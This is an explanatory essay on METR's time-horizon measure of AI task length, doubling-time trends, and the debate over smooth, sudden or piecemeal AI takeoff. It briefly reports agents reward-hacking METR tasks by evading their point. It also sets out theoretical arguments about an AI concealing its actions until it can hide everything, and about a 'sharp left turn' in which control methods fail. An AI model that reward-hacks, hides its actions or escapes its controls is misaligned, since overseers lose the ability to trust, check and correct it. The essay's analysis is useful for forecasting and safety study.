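# Task-length trends across domains and the question of smooth or sudden AI progress

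## How the length of tasks AI can complete is measured

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers have estimated time horizons mostly for software work, and more roughly for mathematics, web use, cyber security, driving and other domains. The estimates bear on whether AI capability grows smoothly or in jumps, and on whether it arrives across many domains at once or piece by piece, two questions that people often confuse. Some readers of the trends conclude that powerful AI will come gradually and unevenly, while others expect a sudden change that a smooth past record would do nothing to rule out.

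The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests the leading AI models. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023, is funded mainly by private philanthropy, and accepts free computing credits but no money from the large AI companies. Its method dates from March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out to compare models that no single existing test could compare. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, cover a narrow band of difficulty, and new models soon solve nearly everything in them. GPT-2, from 2019, scores zero on a test hard enough for a 2025 model. Both can be placed on one scale by measuring how long tasks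 take people, an idea the researcher Richard Ngo had put forward in 2023.

### Tasks, people and runs

METR starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that vary widely in length. The first suite, now known as TH1, had 170 tasks: 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each, and 66 single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR included the single steps so that even the oldest models could pass some tasks. In one three-second task, the agent picks out which of four file names is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it writes code for graphics processors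 to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores every task automatically, which keeps the tasks tidier than most paid work.

METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. It hires contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They measure a task's length by its human baseline, which is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the baseline is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

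The estimates of task length exclude failed attempts, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on tasks of a minute or more. Someone who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes that person longer than three hours, so discarding the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. One of the 2025 paper's main authors defended the choice in a later note for METR, arguing that contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's human data, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the human sample is too small and too closely connected to METR to support the conclusions readers draw from it.

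An agent here is a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now launches six runs, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, that is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed by a trick that evades the point of the task, and rescore them.

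### From success rates to a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that in early 2025, AI models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. Between those lengths, the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR models this decline by fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for outcomes that either happen or don't. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the time a task takes people, so going from one minute to two covers the same distance as going from one hour to two.

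The equation is short. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is zero when the two chances are equal. With task length on a base-2 scale:

log-odds of success = β × log2(horizon / task length)

Fitting the curve means finding two numbers for each agent. The horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, where the log-odds are zero. The slope, β, is the amount the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. An agent with a large β completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. As β gets smaller, the agent fails more of the shorter tasks and completes more of the longer ones.

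Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these predictions:

| Task length for a person | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which predicted success is 80%. That success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

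The gap can be much wider. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is almost eleven times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4 in the equation. The 27 minutes is hard to treat as a separate finding about reliability, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the data at its upper and lower ends independently. According to METR's later note, an agent that improves on hard tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve flattens. A 99% horizon is harder still to measure. The equation can produce one (36 seconds for the agent in the table), but the note's author estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly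 varied tasks in each band of length, with fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

The equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The result was close to a straight line over most of the range, but between about two and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks were hardly harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ordinary improvement can move an agent through the flat range quickly, which could be mistaken for a jump in the record.

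A good fit needs tasks on both sides of the horizon, some that the agent solves and some that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so too few hard tasks remained to set an upper limit, and the estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For earlier models, the error was about a factor of two in each direction. METR has since marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable on its current suite, TH1.1. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

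### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that took people in the baselines about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

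An agent with a two-hour horizon can fail at shorter tasks, and its chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be far from 50%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is thus largely an average over tasks that suit the model and tasks that do not. Human completion time predicts success well across a whole suite but rather poorly for a single task, and a user gains little by rerunning the agent on a task it consistently fails. Some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, so people may keep doing even tasks well below the horizon.

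A two-hour task on METR's scale is one that takes two hours for a contractor who is new to it, a point that readers persistently miss. The contractors have never seen the code, have no colleague to ask, and don't know what was decided last month. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its baselines probably overstate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. Kwa and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes. A handful of fixes in one organisation's code can't establish a general ratio, but they do show that a time horizon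 is meaningless without specifying whose working time was measured.

Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and an agent can have a very different time horizon in another domain.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and draws a line through the points. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025 (with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Over that period, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR (2026) found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, both on the old suite and on a series that used TH1.1 for all but the three oldest models, though growth since 2024 appears faster.

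An increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings. On a linear axis tall enough to include o3, the models from the first few years would all appear near zero and the last few would rise steeply, whatever happened in between. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling has the same height, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, a faster doubling time as a steeper line, and a sudden advance as a point well above the line. This is why the logarithmic version of the chart is usually used to judge whether progress is smooth.

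The same axis shows why the doubling time can be more trustworthy than any single horizon. If every human baseline were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the whole line would move up without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, which at seven months each shifts a forecast by about two years. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moves the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

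An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more troublesome because it changes the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues probably encountered one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. Leaving out the time needed to learn the code greatly shortens the estimate for a ten-minute job but barely changes the estimate for a day-long one. On those estimates the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. METR's tasks may contain a similar error. Most of the longer ones lack human baselines, and METR's later note acknowledges that a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises another possibility that can't be tested with the public data. If stronger contractors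 tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent growth would be faster than the chart shows.

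## What smooth, sudden and piecemeal growth mean, and what each predicts

Knowing whether AI abilities grow smoothly or suddenly over time doesn't settle whether they arrive together or piecemeal across domains, or vice versa. But people who argue about the future of AI have mostly treated the two questions as linked.

Growth is smooth when each new frontier model (the best model at the time of its release) performs about as well as the earlier trend predicted. A jump is a single step that brings much more progress than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. A change of rate is a lasting shift to a faster or slower doubling time, without a sudden change in level. Across domains, capabilities arrive as a package if they rise together because one underlying ability drives them, and piecemeal if they reach a given level at clearly different times, for partly separate reasons.

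### Four combinations

Suppose researchers plot the best horizons in software, mathematics and web use as three lines on one logarithmic chart. If growth is smooth and the domains improve together, the lines are nearly straight and nearly parallel. A model slightly above the software line is also slightly above the other two, and when one line steepens, the others steepen within months. If growth is smooth but piecemeal, each line is still nearly straight, but the slopes differ. Software might pass the one-hour mark several years before web use does, and a model that is better at mathematics might not raise the web-use line.

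If growth is sudden and comes as a package, one model release would lift all three lines by many doublings, even in domains where its developers had given it no special training. Experience with the weaker systems would then prepare people poorly for the strong one. If growth is sudden and piecemeal, every line would have jumps, but on different dates. Mathematics might jump one year because somebody finds a better way to train on proofs, and web use two years later because models learn to read screens reliably. An average over many such lines could still look smooth.

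Parallel lines at different heights are hard to classify, because the domains improve at the same rate but reach any given level at different times. The delay is the number of doublings between the lines multiplied by the doubling time. If the software horizon is two hours and the web horizon is seven and a half minutes, they are four doublings apart. At seven months per doubling, web use reaches a two-hour horizon 28 months after software. The delay falls to 16 months at four months per doubling, and to four months at one month per doubling. The same gap in level can therefore mean piecemeal arrival when growth is slow and nearly simultaneous arrival when growth is fast.

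### Speed and effects on the world

None of the four combinations implies a particular speed. A horizon that doubled every week would still plot as a straight line. The phrase "slow takeoff" tends to obscure this. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano counted takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put current growth at about 5%, so even a "slow" takeoff means an economy growing nearly four times as fast.

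Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* also describes growth that is smooth but fast. In its model, capability rises continuously as training compute increases and algorithms improve. Yet Davidson's central forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

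Christiano's test also measures AI's effect on the economy, and economic growth can jump even when capability does not. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose, as an illustration, that the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total growth is 3.1% in the first year and still below 6% in the sixth, but about 45% in the eleventh, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout.

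Thresholds can also turn steady progress into sudden change. An employer who will hand over a job to AI only at a 98% success rate gets nothing from years of steady improvement, and then may automate the job within months. A sudden leap in capability can also have little visible effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years. A leap in the ability to design vaccines would barely have changed the number of people vaccinated.

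### Many tools or one general ability

The best-known early argument over these questions took place in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and repeats the cycle until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that plan for years. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands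 of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his forecast of a fast, local increase in one AI's capability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", that leaves it far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected gradual progress made up of many parts rather than a sudden, general advance.

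The review scored the predictions about 15 years after the debate began and gave Hanson a modest lead, which several commenters disputed. Its details are more useful than its verdict. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write down a huge amount of knowledge by hand, but the systems that succeeded learn from data, and one design works for text, images and speech. Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power, but progress since then has depended heavily on it. A general method that improves steadily as developers scale it up fits the combination of answers that goes with smooth growth, which neither man was defending.

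K. Eric Drexler renewed the case for many separate systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI would take the form of services, each built for a bounded task, and that a growing collection of them could do everything people want from a general intelligence without any single agent that does it all. One of these services would be developing new services. Drexler's position is therefore piecemeal in structure but doesn't imply that progress will be slow.

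### Whether weaker versions come first

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because, before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already change the world almost as much, so the large effects begin early and grow. His argument relies on the claim that where many well-funded teams compete to make something useful, they have already found the easy gains, so no team gets far ahead all at once. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he applied this to AI research. He suggested that once AI has made the whole field twice as productive, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. A system able to improve itself beyond recognition in a day would have had a predecessor, years before, that could do it in a month, and that predecessor would already have done so.

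Yudkowsky grants that some precursor can always be found in hindsight, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. No earlier company with most of Amazon's ideas had even a tenth of its market value. Some effects also depend on crossing a threshold. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting.

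Yudkowsky put most weight on feedback. In a nuclear pile, each fission sets off a certain number of further fissions on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies away, while in a nearly identical pile at 1.001 it grows without limit. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until an AI past the equivalent threshold abruptly ended everything.

His examples vary in strength. Amazon's dominance is poor evidence about capability, because a firm that is only a little better can win nearly the whole market. AlphaGo is disputed. Christiano attributes the broken trend to money, since lone programmers had written Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and he expects spending on AI to be far too high for that to happen again. The nuclear pile is the hardest example for Christiano to dismiss, because it needs no gap in the technology. But a multiplication factor just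 above one produces slow growth at first, and the two men disagree about how quickly an AI would move past that stage.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also both argue from human evolution. Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not built spacecraft. He concludes that a small change in design can open up a vast range of domains at once, which is a claim about breadth as well as time. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI systems for it, so AI systems will acquire any helpful generality early, while it is still weak.

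Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this line of thought the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects that some team's AI will begin to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without special practice in them. The methods that had kept its behaviour in line would not generalise with it. Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human ability took off when culture began to carry knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck that could disappear. Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection in an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, attributing part of the human takeoff to a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky agreed that the cases differ, but noted that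 brains can't be scaled up or joined together, while an AI can run on more hardware. The single case of human evolution can show that wide generality may come from a small change, but not how likely the current way of building AI is to lead to such a change.

More recent versions of the dispute concern what has produced the progress so far. Helen Toner's 2025 talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* reports the argument that the gains of the past 10 to 15 years came without any big paradigm shift, as developers added changes in architecture, new ways of gathering data, and then reasoning and agents to the same line of work. She compares the field to a tree and asks whether the present branch will keep bearing fruit, or whether researchers will have to go back and try another, perhaps one without language models. A new branch would have its own growth rate, which nobody could predict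 from the earlier trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

Yudkowsky offered fission weapons as a precedent for sudden progress, and Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his own rule. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, worked out how large an exception they were. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sizes a jump by the time the earlier trend would have needed to cover the same ground:

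discontinuity in years = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers count doublings instead of units. They call a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. If progress then continues at a new, faster pace, they generally start a new trend at the third point, so that they don't count a change of rate as a series of jumps.

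Nuclear weapons are an enormous outlier in energy released per kilogram. Grace (2015) reports that explosives doubled on this measure less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the past trend. The same investigation found no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost roughly $10,500 a ton in 1920, while the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 including the Manhattan Project. These prices are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but they show how much a finding of "sudden progress" can depend on the measure.

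AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* traces the jump in explosive power to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, two natural sources on very different scales with nothing in between, and finds "no obvious analog in AI". The chain reaction that Yudkowsky emphasises explains less of the jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over that period, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year.

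AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. They found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either of their two AI cases, which were the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people credit with starting the present era of AI. For AlexNet, they had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

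A ten-year threshold is far too coarse for time horizons. The whole rise from GPT-2 to o3 was nearly twelve doublings, which at 207 days each is less than seven years of progress, so it would not have counted as a substantial discontinuity even if it had happened all at once. To qualify, a model would need about 200,000 times the previous best horizon, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into a century of full-time work. AI Impacts' formula still works if the unit is months. Suppose that horizons double every seven months and that, seven months after the last record, a model appears with 16 times the horizon. That is four doublings, or 28 months of progress, in seven months, which makes a discontinuity of 21 months. Discontinuities of that size are the ones to look for in the software record.

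### The argument from the trends

METR published its first horizon estimates after nearly all of these positions had taken shape. With horizon data, someone who expects gradual and piecemeal change can now make the case in four premises:

1. Time horizons measure capability in the domains to which researchers have applied them.
2. In those domains, the best horizon has grown smoothly.
3. Levels and growth rates differ from one domain to another.
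4. What has held so far will go on holding, up to the levels at which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world.

Therefore, powerful capabilities will arrive gradually and piecemeal.

Both halves of the conclusion need premises 1 and 4. Gradual arrival also needs premise 2, and piecemeal arrival also needs premise 3, so either half can fail without the other. Premise 1 is harder to meet than it looks, because tidy tasks that a program can score may leave out much of what makes real work hard. Premise 2 depends on how far a point can be from the chosen line before it counts as a jump, and on whether that line was straight to begin with.

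The different heights and slopes in premise 3 show that domains reach a given level at different times, but not that their trends have separate causes. One general ability could drive progress in every domain and still produce longer horizons in software than in web use, if software offers more training data or if the difficulty of its tasks rises more slowly with length. A sudden rise in that ability would then lengthen horizons in all the domains at the same time.

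Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about premise 4. Christiano expects a kind of continuity even while AI speeds up its own development. Yudkowsky expects the break to come from a process that has barely begun, so past data contain no example of it. The word "arrive" is also ambiguous. Horizon curves describe what AI systems can do on tests, and they could rise gradually while employment or military power changes abruptly.

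### What each position forbids

These positions differ a great deal in how much they expose to refutation before the end of the story.

| Position | What would count against it | What it never ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | One team's system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world across most kinds of work within weeks | A faster growth rate for the whole economy; rapid progress in one narrow field |
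| Drexler | A single general agent outperforms collections of specialised services, even at developing AI | Very fast progress, with AI automating AI research |
| Christiano | Heavily funded domains leap from well below human level to well above it; world output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it | Doubling times that keep shrinking; jumps in fields where few people had tried |
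| Yudkowsky | AI drives a four-year doubling of world output, and no sudden break follows | Smooth growth, stagnation or a leap in any particular domain before the break |
| Soares | AI comes to master many fields without special training, and the methods of controlling it keep working | Smooth test results right up to the turn |

The predictions in Christiano's row are the easiest to check against horizon curves. In 2021 he predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and that coding assistants would improve in small steps from a poor start. He also named circumstances that would cause a sudden takeoff even if he is right about the technology, such as people refusing for years to use AI in AI research and then changing their minds.

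He complained that Yudkowsky's view was much harder to pin down. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. He said he would be "mildly" surprised if AI had become a pretty big deal ten years later without anything like general intelligence. He makes confident predictions about what happens after AI passes a certain point, but few about the years before it.

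A smooth record can't refute a view that allows almost any record, but it can make that view less likely relative to one that predicted smoothness. Suppose Christiano's position gave a 90% chance to a horizon record without jumps, and Yudkowsky's gave it 60%. These numbers are invented, and neither man has endorsed them. A reader who started at even odds should move to 60–40 in Christiano's favour after seeing a smooth record. A clear jump would have moved that reader further, to 80–20 in Yudkowsky's favour.

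## Whether the software trend contains jumps

No model on METR's software chart clearly jumps ahead of the trend before it, although the trend became steeper around 2024. Since spring 2026, the best models have come so close to the limit of what METR's task suite can measure that METR could have missed a large jump.

### The series from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's estimates come in three versions, and comparing figures from different versions can create an apparent jump or hide a real one. The 2025 estimates use the original suite, TH1. In January 2026, METR switched to TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. GPT-2, GPT-3 and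 GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

The third version dates from March 3, 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note METR published later that month, explains that the fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model solves most of the suite, so most of its data lie on the high part of the curve. A flatter curve through those points reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Because the error grew with capability, it had made the whole trend look steeper than it was.

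The table lists the three versions separately, with 95% intervals in brackets where they exist. The rounded values come from Lee. The uncorrected value for GPT-5.2 comes from akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, and the uncorrected value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI*.

| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 before the correction | TH1.1 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
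| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 sec | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 sec | – | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
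| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | about 3 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 h (1.4–6.9) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 6.6 h | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 14.5 h (upper limit 98) | 12.0 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

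The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shows roughly how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1, or 4.7 doublings, and 61 times on TH1.1, or 5.9 doublings, though neither model had changed. METR had also moved its tests to new software, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. The new mix of tasks therefore accounts for most of the extra 1.3 doublings, which are equal to more than five months of progress at the rate measured on TH1.1 since 2023.

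### Doubling times and the data behind them

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (162–223) |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 values for models before 2023 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (129–211) |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days |
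| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days |
| Update of November 20, 2026 | TH2 | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

METR gives no interval for either of the figures for the trend since 2024. The TH1 trends use 17 models that were the best of their time, and the TH1.1 trends use 11. The sets of models overlap but are not identical, so part of the difference between 165 and 131 days may come from the choice of models. Most of the difference comes from METR's revised estimates, which fell for the GPT-4 models and rose for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

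All the doubling times except the last also predate the March correction, but the correction would change them little. In the uncorrected TH1.1 figures, the horizon doubled six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove about a third of one doubling and lengthen an 89-day doubling time by roughly five days.

The periods in the table overlap, and the figure since 2023 includes a slow stretch that the figure since 2024 mostly leaves out. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o's was five minutes fourteen months later. That is half a doubling, whereas the long-run rate would have produced two. A fit that begins at the end of such a slow stretch will be steep even if part of the later growth is only a return to the long-run trend.

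The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written soon after the release of TH1.1, argues that the faster rate is real but temporary. METR's original report had suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points, and the post treats the new estimates as confirmation. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers will no longer be able to scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. While reinforcement learning takes up a small share of a developer's computing budget, the developer can increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

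Tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 110 days, or 3.6 months, the same as in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. So the expected slowdown had not appeared in METR's headline figure by then. However, the update uses different tasks, and a slowdown lasting a few months would barely change a fit over several years.

### A jump, a bend or a steady acceleration

METR has also tested whether growth is exponential at all. With *t* for time, the three curves it compared have these forms at their simplest:

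linear: horizon = a + b × t

exponential: horizon = a × 2^(t / D)

hyperbolic: horizon = a / (T − t)

Under linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, while under exponential growth it has a constant doubling time, D. On the hyperbolic curve, the horizon doubles each time the period remaining until the date T halves, so the doublings come faster and the horizon becomes infinite at T. According to METR, the exponential curve fits the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than the linear or hyperbolic curve does. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, so tiny differences in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

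This comparison makes a hyperbolic curve unlikely for the first six years of the series. It does not distinguish one steady exponential from two exponentials joined in 2024, and its data end before most 2025 models.

On a logarithmic chart, a single change of rate bends the line once, while steady acceleration keeps it curving upward. The evidence best supports a single bend around 2024. The bend appears on both TH1 and TH1.1 and involves successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a single outlier model cannot explain it.

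The flat range that Fithian found between about two and 30 minutes could account for part of the bend. It can exaggerate growth in 2024, when the best horizon passed through most of that range, going from five minutes with GPT-4o to 40 minutes with o1. But it does not explain the fast growth in 2025, when the best horizon was already above the range. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours. That is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one about every 100 days. Stopping at GPT-5.2 instead gives a doubling time of about 117 days.

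The statistical model in Fithian's reanalysis estimates each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solves and fails, without using task length, and only then converts ability into time. Plotted on a suitable scale, these abilities are almost identical to METR's horizons, so the regular trend does not depend on using human time as the unit. But converting the abilities into time with Fithian's own curve substantially changes several models' horizons in the range of two to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. The same test results could therefore show a jump on one scale and none on the other.

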